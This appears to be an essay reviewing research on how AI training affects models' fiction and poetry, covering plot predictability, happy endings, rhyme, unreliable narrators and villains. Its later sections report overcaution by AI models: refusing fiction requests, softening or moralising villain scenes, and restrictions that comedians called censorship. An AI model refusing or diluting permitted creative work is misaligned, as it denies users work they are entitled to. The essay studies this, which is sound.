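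That voice does suit some writers. In both amateur collections, the model's style is closer to the human text after RLVR than the base model's is. Someone who posts stories on a site like StoryStar may get a continuation that fits quite well, but a more literary writer gets much the same continuation, which doesn't suit their work.

The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people notice or mind a 22% drop in unevenness. The results show at which stage each change appears, but not which training data or rewards cause it. OLMo is the only model in the study with a version from every stage. The emotion classifier put only 66% of test sentences in the right one of four groups, though random errors would normally make the gap between human and model text look smaller than it is.

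### Guessing how a story ends

The OLMo study measures surprise as an emotion in individual sentences, which isn't the same as whether the plot surprises the reader. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring plot surprise. At each sentence from 10% of the way through a story, a language model writes 100 guesses at the ending, and a second model counts how many don't match what happens. More guesses will be wrong when a story keeps its outcome open.

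In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a husband walks a guest home and goes up to see her small apartment. With 91% of the story told, 45% of the guesses were still wrong. In one wrong guess, he pulls her towards him.

Across the last fifth of a story, 61% of guesses failed for *New Yorker* fiction, 38% for StoryStar and 31% for Tell Me a Story, but only 22% for stories by ten leading models. The AI judge in EQ-Bench scores the models higher than *The New Yorker*, with averages of 82 and 79 out of 100. None of its 22 criteria directly measures tension.

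The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The model that guesses the endings, Qwen3-32B, is itself a trained assistant. Since different companies' models tend to write similar stories, it may guess another model's ending because it would have written the same one. Sui and colleagues used a different model to judge the guesses, but that doesn't remove this problem. They also asked five expert annotators to rate the tension in six stories, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the measure. But all six stories were by AI models, so this is little evidence that the comparison with human authors is fair.

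Predictable endings also seem to reflect a tendency more than a limit on what models can do. With only a prompt, GPT-5.2 already had a late failure rate of 33%, similar to the amateur writers. When Sui and colleagues had models first write a detailed plan of what each scene should reveal and withhold, the rate rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 33% to 44% for GPT-5.2. The study included no base models, so the tendency could come from any stage of training.

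### Do trained models prefer happy endings?

The most detailed evidence on the shape of AI plots is now old. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the titles, genres and opening situations of recent films, with the names changed, and had it write a synopsis for each. Annotators experienced in analysing stories then labelled the plots of 440 synopses, some written by GPT-4 and some by people.

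Plots that decline gradually made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots that fall, recover and fall again made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises from misery to success were more common in GPT-4's synopses (13.0%) than in the human ones (4.4%). In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a hero gets into trouble and out again, which was also the most common human plot. GPT-4 also tended to place the major setback and the climax too early and to resolve them quickly.

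Newer studies report a similar tendency towards positive stories. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people and models wrote stories together, and the models followed the mood the person had set but made it more positive. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found friendlier relationships between characters in science fiction written by models than in human stories. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), describes work in which ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about non-citizens. The stories tended to be heroic journeys towards economic success, with little about trauma or irregular migration status.

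OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations fit this pattern less well. After RLVR, 10.9% of the sentences express sadness or loss, compared with 8.6% in the human text, and 5.6% express warmth, compared with 6.4%. Fear is also slightly more common than in the human text. Training made the continuations less angry and less curious, but not more cheerful.

Both results could be right. A *New Yorker* opening sets a mood before the model starts writing, whereas a model that invents the whole plot can choose the mood itself. A story full of sad sentences can also end with a reconciliation.

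Preference training is a plausible cause of the happy endings. Raters in the poetry contests tended to prefer pleasant poems, and the early model rewarded for positive sentiment ended its stories at weddings. Tian and colleagues mention RLHF as one possible explanation, but they compared GPT-4 only with people. A model could just as easily learn to end stories happily from its SFT examples. Counting the happy endings in the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model would separate the two explanations.

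### The pull towards rhyme

Rhyme and stanza length in poems are easier to count than happy endings in stories. For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) collected about 5,700 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts that asked for 24 forms and styles on about 40 subjects. They compared these with about 3,700 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations.

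Both models strongly tended to rhyme, use a regular iambic beat and write in quatrains (four-line stanzas). Quatrains made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but only 17% of the human ones. When asked for a limerick, which normally has five lines, GPT-4 once wrote five rhyming quatrains. Free verse and prose poems made up 22% of the human sample and 8% of the requests to the models, but this difference is too small to explain the gap in quatrains.

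Walt Whitman rarely rhymed, but when Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in his style in 2023, most of the results were rhymed quatrains. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the new poems used a different form.

*Generative AI mode collapse*, a short web page about the loss of variety in trained models, describes the pull towards rhyme as a side effect of preference training and instruction tuning. It mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poems or quietly steer unrhymed text towards rhyme. This could happen because anyone can tell at a glance whether a poem rhymes, while judging free verse takes more time and some experience. Hurried raters might therefore reward rhyme, much as OpenAI's raters seem to have rewarded copied summaries.

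But base models may also lean towards rhyme. In the coffee poems printed in West and Potts, both assistants rhyme in couplets, and the base model's poem ends by rhyming "insane" with "brain". A lot of older English verse rhymes, and base models were presumably trained on much of it. Preference training could then turn a common choice into a nearly automatic one, as it seems to have done with the number 7. This is a guess, because none of these studies counts rhymes before and after preference training.

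The evidence from later models is thin. In one example from 2025, GPT-4.5 switched to rhyme when it continued a Czech free-verse poem. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* describes the result as something like a clichéd romantic poem. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) found that human poems varied more in how much spacing they used, while most models' poems clustered at higher levels. Instructions about form moved several features of GPT-5.2's poems towards the human average, but the poems could still be too much alike.

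*Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes seven months of coaching a language model in Hebrew through prompts, as in a poetry workshop. The model learned to write coherent free verse in a contemporary style, but it never produced classical rhyme and metre consistently. Rhyme may be a safe default only in languages in which a model already rhymes well.

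## Does honesty training make ambiguity and unreliable narrators harder to write?

Developers deliberately train models to be honest, which may make unreliable narrators and ambiguous endings harder for them to write, since an unreliable narrator says false things and an ambiguous ending holds back the truth. Researchers have compared AI stories with human ones and tested how well models understand unreliable narrators. None of those studies changed a model's honesty training and measured the effect on its fiction, so nobody can yet say that honesty training causes any difficulty. The evidence still makes some versions of this idea more likely than others.

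### A narrator with and without explanations

Suppose the hungry bear gives her own account of what happened to the seal:

> The seal left on Tuesday. She didn't say goodbye, which was just like her. I had eaten nothing for nine days, but that evening I wasn't hungry, and I slept very well. The gulls keep fussing over the red patch on the ice. We get strong sunsets in March. I am looking after her scarf, though I don't suppose she will want it back.

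The bear has almost certainly eaten the seal, but she never says so. A version that explains itself might go like this:

> I told everyone that the seal had left on Tuesday. Perhaps I needed to believe it too. I had eaten nothing for nine days, but that evening I wasn't hungry, and a cold weight settled in my chest. The red patch on the ice was not the sunset. I held her scarf and finally understood that hunger can make a stranger of any friend.

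The events are the same, but most of the cues have gone.

| Cue in the first version | What it suggests | In the second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She stops being hungry after nine days | She has eaten something | Still there, but the confession leaves nothing to work out |
| "which was just like her" | She blames the seal for disappearing | Lost |
| "I slept very well" | She feels no guilt, or won't admit to any | Lost, with a cold weight in her chest instead |
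| She explains the red patch when only gulls have noticed it | She knows what it looks like | Lost, because she corrects her own excuse |
| She doubts that the seal will want the scarf | She knows the seal isn't coming back | Lost, with a moral instead |

The second bear is more honest than the first, and some readers will like her better. But she reveals her own unreliability before the reader can discover it.

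### Three routes from honesty to fiction

A model might write the second version because it treats the bear's lies as its own. Honesty training could teach a model not to deceive the person it is talking to, or it could teach the cruder lesson that false sentences get low scores. A model that learned the cruder lesson would avoid having the bear explain blood by saying "We get strong sunsets in March."

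Honesty training would mainly affect narrators who say false things. They would correct themselves or confess, and the model might add a note that the story doesn't reflect its views. Stating in the prompt that the narrator is lying should help, because it makes clear that the false claims are the narrator's. Ambiguous endings should mostly be unaffected, since the model can report exactly what a character saw and heard without settling what it meant.

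Alternatively, the model might have no trouble with lies but carry over a habit of being clear. Assistants earn good ratings for stating their conclusion and leaving no doubt about what they mean. In a story, that habit would produce lines like the one about hunger making a stranger of any friend. It should affect every kind of story, including those with trustworthy narrators, and damage open endings at least as much as unreliable narrators.

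Honesty isn't the only reason to reward clear answers, which are also more useful and quicker to rate. The guidelines for WritingPreferenceBench, for example, included clarity as part of good writing. So even strong evidence that models explain too much wouldn't show that honesty training caused this.

The assistant's own voice could also replace the narrator's. The second bear sounds thoughtful, fair and ready to admit a mistake, like an assistant that a user has just corrected. If this is the problem, a boastful bear, a jealous clockmaker and a stupid general should all sound alike, and the model should do worst with the narrators least like an assistant. It should also have trouble with a truthful narrator who has an unpleasant voice, which wouldn't happen if it were only avoiding falsehoods.

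The trained OLMo model's continuations all have nearly the same style, which fits this. But that model's training included much more than honesty, and a single style isn't necessarily an assistant's style.

### What the developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and explains at length what the company means by honesty. It sets a higher standard than many people do, since Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a disappointing present.

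Under their description of a non-deceptive assistant, Claude should never try to create a false impression, whether through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. The bear misleads the reader by much the same methods. It is technically true that she wasn't hungry that evening, and her emphasis on the sunsets is selective. A model that applied this rule to its narrators couldn't write her.

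Anthropic avoids that result by distinguishing between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. Honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions. When a user asks, Claude can write a persuasive essay, play a role, or even lie to them without being dishonest.

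A story told by a bear also fits the definition of a performative assertion. The constitution defines deception as creating false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. An unreliable narrator doesn't meet that definition when the person asked for one, because they have agreed to be misled while reading the story.

Context can also make the exemption clear without an explicit request. In Anthropic's example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user knows the answer is about the practice of tarot. Similarly, a reader who opens a short story knows it is fiction.

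A model could still draw the wrong lesson from honesty training. Anthropic counts deliberately vague or noncommittal answers as dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. An open ending has a different purpose, but a model that learned only to avoid noncommittal text might resolve it anyway. Claude may also add a caveat to a persuasive essay saying that the essay doesn't reflect its considered views. That caveat is harmless after an essay, but a similar one would spoil a story told by an unreliable narrator.

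These honesty principles apply only to what Claude itself asserts. Whether it should help with material about deception is a question of avoiding harm, so models' low scores when playing deceitful characters may have more to do with harmlessness than honesty.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version in October 2026, which reorganises the company's guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that description, honesty concerns the model's own knowledge and conduct, so it doesn't cover the bear's excuse about the sunset.

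The Model Spec update also removes much of the detailed style guidance. That might leave fewer rules about tidy answers to carry over into fiction, but it probably won't change much by itself. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

Neither company's document is evidence of how its models write. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Spec is partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb it. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. But even when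 a distinction is clear on paper, the model still has to learn it from examples and scores. If few of those involve narrators who lie, the model gets little practice in applying it.

The documents show that Anthropic wants its models to be willing to write narrators who lie. They do less to discourage stories that state their themes outright. "Hunger can make a stranger of any friend" states a theme but isn't a lie, so exempting fictional lies from honesty rules doesn't discourage it.

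### How AI stories differ from published ones

The evidence is also strongest for explained themes. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read 10,272 published short stories by human authors and write, for each one, a prompt that could have led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from those prompts. Including the human ones, there were 61,608 stories, with an average length of about 4,750 words.

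To find out how the stories differed, Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 turn 600 of them into structured outlines covering plot, time, perspective and other aspects. GPT-5.1 then compared the six outlines for each prompt, without being told who had written which story, and proposed questions that might tell them apart. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 304 questions, such as how explicitly a story states its themes and how often it jumps across time.

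Gemini 3 Flash answered these questions for every story. Two people checked its answers on 12 stories, and it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.84 compared with 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring, but 12 stories is a small sample for a collection of this size.

A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, distinguished human from AI stories with a score of 93.2%. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar habits, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The differences are therefore mostly in the storytelling, and polishing the sentences of an AI draft will leave most of them in place.

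Thirty core features separated human from AI stories consistently across all five models. The table gives the percentages for some of them.

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
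| The resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The story presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| The story conveys emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| The story conveys emotion mainly by naming it | 29% | 8% |

The AI stories averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale for how explicitly a story states its themes or morals, and the human ones averaged 3.28. AI stories also followed a more continuous chain of cause and effect and jumped less in time. The second version of the bear's account has several of the AI traits, including the weight in her chest, the moment of understanding and the moral.

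Unreliable narrators depend on readers rethinking what they have read. The closest StoryScope feature measures how far a surprise forces the reader to reinterpret earlier scenes. Human stories scored 3.28 out of 5 and AI stories 2.95. This difference is in the expected direction but only half as large as the one for explicit themes. None of the core features directly measures whether the narrator is trustworthy. Russell and colleagues also write that human authors are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but they don't give a percentage.

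The human stories were more unusual too. Among the six stories for each prompt, the human one had the rarest combination of features 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

### Did the prompts give the themes away?

Some of these differences may come from how Russell and colleagues set up the comparison. They told Gemini to convey each story's distinctive "essence / theme / style" in the prompt for that story. One prompt they print, about a bioarchaeologist who helps the police with burned human remains, says that the work challenges her academic detachment and forever changes her view of the living and the dead.

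This prompt includes the theme and an ending in which the heroine comes to see things differently, so a model's story will probably mention both. The human author wrote without such a summary. The prompts could therefore inflate the figures for explicit themes and for endings that depend on inner understanding.

The short prompts could also inflate the figure for missing subplots, because a prompt of at most 120 words has little room for a second plot. Story length seems unlikely to explain the differences between human and AI stories. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote only about half as much as the prompts requested, but Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than requested on average, and a feature counted as core only if it held for them too. The classifier also did equally well when Russell and colleagues compared human and AI stories of similar length.

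The human authors had another advantage, because their stories had been selected and edited for publication. Their first drafts might have explained more. A fairer test would give people and models the same premise, with no theme in it, and compare their drafts.

The prompts probably don't explain everything, since they contain no instructions to describe emotions as feelings in the chest or to draw tidier morals about the protagonist. But they may explain part of the gap between 52% and 77%, so it's risky to attribute the whole gap to training.

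### Which route fits the differences?

The stated themes fit best with a habit of clarity carried over from assistant answers, but that habit doesn't easily explain how the stories handle emotion. If models had simply learned to spell things out, their stories should contain statements like "she was afraid" more often than human stories do, but they contain them much less often.

One possible answer is that a tightening chest isn't very subtle. A model may have learned the common advice to show emotions instead of naming them, but still show them so plainly that no reader could miss them. The first bear shows the difference. "I slept very well" also concerns her body, but the reader has to notice what is missing from it. This answer is reasonable but untested, because StoryScope's categories don't measure how much the reader has to infer.

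The evidence that the assistant's voice carries over into fiction is mixed. AI stories address the reader directly less often than human stories do, even though an assistant constantly speaks to a user. They average 0.07 on a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (frequent), compared with 0.28 for human stories. (Russell and colleagues report these averages as percentages at one point, which makes direct address sound more common than it is.) But a narrator who steps back to comment on the theme sounds rather like an assistant summing up, and Claude's narrators were the most uniform in voice of all the sources.

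StoryScope provides the least evidence on whether models treat a narrator's lies as their own. Its figures would look much the same if every AI model could write excellent lying narrators but did so only when a user asked. The prompts came from existing stories and rarely had to specify whether a narrator was reliable, so a model could make an unreliable narrator reliable and still follow the prompt.

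More importantly, Russell and colleagues compared finished AI models with people, not with the same models before training. Explained themes could already be common in a base model's stories, or they could come from SFT examples, from raters who like to know what a story means, or from imitating another model's stories. Honesty training is another possible cause, but the data don't show that it is the most likely one.

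The five models come from five companies, and their differences suggest that training choices matter. GPT-5.4 subverted the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the others, and tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, and events in Claude's stories escalated the least. The tendency towards clarity is therefore stronger in some models than in others, but explaining why would require a lot of knowledge about each company's training.

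Researchers could find out at which training stage the explaining begins by asking StoryScope's questions about stories from the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model. To isolate the effect of honesty training, they would also need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in their honesty data. Training that reduces hallucination, a model's habit of inventing facts, would need the same kind of comparison. It should not affect fiction if the model learns when invention is welcome, but it should make stories more cautious if the model learns only to invent less.

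### Can models recognise an unreliable narrator?

A simpler explanation for the absence of lying narrators is that models don't understand them well enough. To write the first version of the bear's account, an author has to judge what a reader will notice. A model that can't tell when a narrator is lying might struggle to write one whose lies readers can detect.

Brei, Henry and colleagues tested this in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025), using a dataset called TUNA. It has 817 short first-person texts, of which 499 are excerpts from fiction and the rest are blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with degrees in English literature labelled each text for three kinds of unreliability.

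The simplest kind of unreliable narrator depends on verbal tics, such as hedging, a defensive tone or admitting to a poor memory ("It was so long ago, it's hard to remember"). Another kind depends on a second point of view, usually that of a character who contradicts the narrator. A gull, for example, might tell the bear that it watched the seal's last evening. The narrator can also describe an unreliable past self and show no sign of having changed.

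The remaining kind depends on the narrator resembling a familiar type of character. A naïf doesn't understand what is going on, a madman is overwhelmed by emotion, a pícaro is a cunning rogue with an excuse for everything, and a clown presents events in a new light. In one of the researchers' examples, people call the clown a coward, but he sees himself as "my own liberator".

Six models were then tested on assigning the same labels. The table shows the lowest and highest scores with up to three worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The score is a macro-averaged F1, which gives each label equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

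| Source of unreliability | Possible labels | Best score expected from random guessing | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal tics | 2 | 50% | 42% | 64% |
| A second point of view | 3 | 33% | 19% | 34% |
| A familiar type of character | 5 | 20% | 15% | 31% |

These are poor results. The annotators agreed well even before discussing their differences (0.71 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect), so the task isn't hopelessly subjective. Brei and colleagues conclude that verbal tics are easiest for models and character types hardest, but the scores don't clearly show this, because guessing gives lower scores on a task with five possible labels than on a task with two. Compared with guessing, the best model did worst on second points of view.

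Low scores may also be partly due to unfamiliar definitions. After training on labelled fiction, the smallest Llama model improved from 24% to 34% on second points of view. The largest gained less from this training and generally did better with a few examples in its prompt.

Applying these scores to the models in StoryScope would be wrong, because the test used models such as Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, which were small or are now old. All six models had also been through post-training, so if honesty training had damaged their reading of unreliable narrators, the damage would have looked like weak understanding in the scores.

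TUNA also leaves out many of the narrators who matter most here. Following the critic Wayne Booth, Brei and colleagues include only narrators who are mistaken or deceive themselves, not those who mislead deliberately. The bear would therefore count only if she has persuaded herself about the sunsets. Even then, she has few verbal tics and nobody contradicts her aloud, so a model would have to recognise her as a rogue from the content of her excuses.

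The definition of verbal tics also complicates measuring the effect of honesty training. Phrases like "I think", "maybe" and "it seems that" count as signs of unreliability when a narrator uses several of them, but assistants also use them to express uncertainty carefully. A model that carries this habit into its fiction could therefore produce more narrators who count as unreliable, even if none of them gives the reader a good reason to doubt what happened.

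### What older models missed

An earlier paper, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested models on complete stories. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 stories that they had never published online, so no model could have seen them in training. Ten of the stories had unreliable narrators. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and each writer rated the summaries of their own work out of 4 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and analysis.

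All three models summarised stories less well when the narrator was unreliable. GPT-4's average score fell from 3.45 to 3.28, Claude's from 3.29 to 2.89 and Llama's from 2.60 to 2.45. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this difference, and the models all summarised the same small set of stories, so the three declines aren't independent evidence. Some writers' stories may also have been harder to summarise for other reasons.

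A model could miss that a narrator is unreliable, as GPT-4 did with one story. The narrator calls himself practical and says he wants a small, normal life. He then meets a girl he thinks is just like him, and mentions that she loves travelling. GPT-4 reported that the two share a desire for a simple life. It accepted his view of both himself and the girl, although the only detail about her suggests otherwise. One of the writers complained that a summary was missing the "second layer", because the narrator "is not really to be trusted".

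Still, GPT-4 already handled most of these stories fairly well, averaging 3.28 out of 4. Weak understanding could have explained a lot in 2024, but it is a less convincing explanation for models that can now write several thousand words with a coherent plot. Neither TUNA nor the study of summaries tested any of these newer models, though.

Writing an unreliable narrator also differs from reading one. A reader has to work out the truth from cues, whereas a writer can decide in advance that the bear ate the seal and then choose what the narrator leaves out. Sui and colleagues had models plan their stories in detail first, and found that models can do more of this than they usually do. The study didn't test lying narrators, but it makes it less likely that models completely lack the ability to write them.

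A model's poor reading could still affect fiction if the model is used as a judge. Subbiah and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude to rate the summaries that the writers had rated. On quality of analysis, GPT-4's ratings correlated weakly with the writers' (0.21), and Claude's hardly at all (0.02). Claude gave full marks for analysis to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave them to 39%.

A judge that misses the second layer in a summary may well miss it in a story. Given the bear's two accounts, it could read the first as a flat piece about a seal who went away, and prefer the second because it has feelings and a point. If a developer trained a model on enough choices like that, the model would stop writing narrators like the lying bear, even if nobody had rewarded honesty.

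## Does harmlessness training weaken villains and dark subjects?

Villains threaten, insult and harm people, so training an assistant to be harmless could easily make them less convincing. But villains can fail in several ways, and not all of them look like excessive caution. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which the bear lures the seal to her death:

> "The others have gone," said the bear. "I told them you wanted to be alone. Come and sit by me. The ice is thicker here."

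The bear has separated the seal from her friends with a lie and now offers to keep her safe. A model could spoil this scene in at least four ways.

| Problem | What happens to the scene |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing | The model declines to write it |
| Softening | The bear turns out to be lonely and only wants company |
| Moralising | The bear eats the seal, and the narrator adds that cruelty leaves us all alone in the end |
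| Crude aggression | "Come here, you stupid seal, or I'll tear you to pieces!" |

Counting refusals misses answers that are softened or come with a lecture. In an example from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a user asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model replies that the question "requires a careful response", offers some rather tame suggestions, and then lectures the user about obliterating a city in the literal sense. An AI judge correctly recorded this as a normal answer, since the model did answer the question.

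Crude aggression is the exception, because the threat to tear the seal to pieces is more violent than the bear's original lines. Excessive gentleness therefore doesn't explain it. The model may have learned to avoid manipulation in particular, or it may just be bad at writing it.

### How often do models refuse to write fiction?

Current models almost never refuse ordinary requests for fiction. Russell and colleagues asked five models for a total of 51,360 stories based on published ones, and the models refused 24 times, or about once in 2,100 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 13 of the refusals and Gemini 3 Flash made the other 11.

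The rate could be much higher for requests involving explicit sex or gore, since the short prompts may have left out the most graphic parts of the original stories.

The models didn't avoid grim settings either. Gemini's settings were the bleakest of all the sources, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. Since the AI stories rarely had morally mixed protagonists, a model can apparently write a miserable world and still keep its main character good.

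Complaints about censorship were more common with earlier models. In a 2024 audit, Yaaseen Mahomed and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could write scripts for popular television shows. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged many scripts, including real ones and some that ChatGPT had written. That tool is a separate program that checks text for prohibited content, so the result shows little about how training had changed ChatGPT's own writing.

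In another study from 2024, Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had 20 professional comedians try writing with AI models. Some described the models' restrictions as censorship, partly because the restrictions shut out the perspectives of minority groups. Most also found the models' material bland. The comedians used models from 2023, and the low refusal rate in StoryScope suggests that outright refusal is now a much smaller problem for fiction.

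### Eight hundred heroes and villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models play villains when they agree to. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses characters and scenes from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels and assigned them traits such as "loyal" or "manipulative". The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes.

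Each model received a character's profile and a description of the scene, with instructions to perform as an expert actor. An AI judge then looked for moments when the character behaved inconsistently with the profile, and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The final score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating, and $T$ is the number of turns in which the character speaks. A character with one flaw of severity 3 in four turns would score $5 - 1.5 - 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8$. The bonus for each turn is there because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

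The table gives the average scores, along with how common each level was among the 54,591 portrayals in the full collection.

| Moral level | Share of the full collection | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

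Scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains, and 0.43 of that drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Each extra point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so the gap is equivalent to about one more minor slip in the average villain's portrayal. The models are consistently worse at playing villains, but they aren't completely unable to do it.

The turn bonus could also account for some of the gap. Four extra turns are worth 0.6 points, so if paragons had longer conversations than villains, paragons would score higher even with the same number of mistakes. Yi and colleagues don't report the number of turns at each level.

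The pattern was almost the same when the prompt told the model "you are" the character instead of telling it to play the role. Egoists are slightly more common than paragons in the full collection but still score much worse, so the rarity of villains in fiction isn't a good explanation for the pattern.

Reasoning step by step before answering didn't improve villain scores. Across seven models that can work with or without it, the average score was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without. Three models improved and four got worse, so reasoning probably had no effect, although Yi and colleagues suggest that it might make models more cautious.

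### Maeve and Erawan

One scene in the paper illustrates the crude aggression. Maeve, an ancient queen and expert manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original novel, she tries to seduce him by taking the form of other women, and he turns her down.

GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score, wrote a tense conversation in which Maeve smiles, hints about home and probes for weaknesses. Erawan acts amused and reveals little. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning, the two are soon shouting. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he threatens to send her back "in pieces".

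The judge deducted 4 points from each of GLM's characters and 8 from each of Claude's. Before the bonus for turns, GLM's Maeve would score $5 - 2 - 0.4 = 2.6$. Claude's Maeve, whose worst mistake had a severity of 5, would score $5 - 4 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Yi and colleagues use this scene to argue that models replace complex manipulation with shallow aggression. But the judge took 9 points off Claude's version because characters gave away secrets, compared with 7 for the shoving, snarling and rage. Maeve reveals the location of a key (5 points) and Erawan talks about his brother (4 points). A schemer who volunteers useful information sounds a bit like an assistant, so this fits the idea that the assistant's habits carry over into its characters. However, this is only one scene, and GLM's Erawan also lost points for being too open when he admitted he was bored.

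The paper suggests that safety guardrails may penalise deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. That could explain the shouting, but so could a lack of skill. To write Maeve well, a model has to keep track of what she knows, what Erawan suspects and what she wants him to believe. Writing threats requires none of this, and many human beginners also write villains who shout.

### Do the scores point to safety training?

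Yi and colleagues present safety training as the root cause of the problem. But they tested only finished models and never compared a model before and after safety training. An AI judge did all the scoring, and the paper reports no human ratings to check it against.

Their argument relies partly on the Claude models, which they describe as highly safety-aligned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 10th and Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th out of 18 entries for villains, despite ranking near the top of a general leaderboard for chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came below both, and the paper doesn't suggest that either had unusually strict safety training. (The ranking uses Qwen3-Max's score with reasoning, which is 2.33. Without reasoning it scores 2.48, the same as Claude Opus 4.1.)

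A model could also have a low villain score because it is bad at role-play in general, so the drop in score from paragons to villains better measures any special difficulty with evil characters. The table shows this drop for the seven models that Yi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, using the scores without reasoning.

| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
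| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

The Claude models have slightly larger drops on average than the others (0.70 compared with 0.62), but the drops for Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Max are about as large. This is weak support for the claim that highly aligned models have disproportionately large drops.

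The results for individual traits are also less clear than Yi and colleagues suggest. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. The researchers emphasise that "hypocritical" (3.55) and "deceitful" (3.54) were among the hardest traits for villains, as we would expect if honesty and harmlessness training were responsible.

But "loyal" was just as hard to portray. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. Loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, higher than any trait in the paper's list of the hardest villain traits, though there were only 23 loyal villains. Safety training doesn't discourage loyalty, so perhaps loyalty and deceit are both hard because they depend on a history between characters, which a model has to convey in a short scene.

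The easiest and hardest villains don't differ in the expected way either. Four of the five hardest are labeled "manipulative", but so are three of the five easiest, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*.

The large drop at egoists seems better explained by the assistant's character carrying over into the role than by a specific aversion to harm. Selfishness isn't especially harmful, but it is close to the opposite of an assistant's helpfulness. If training mainly suppressed harmful behaviour, the biggest drop should come when characters start trying to hurt people, but the drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09.

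### One model before and after preference training

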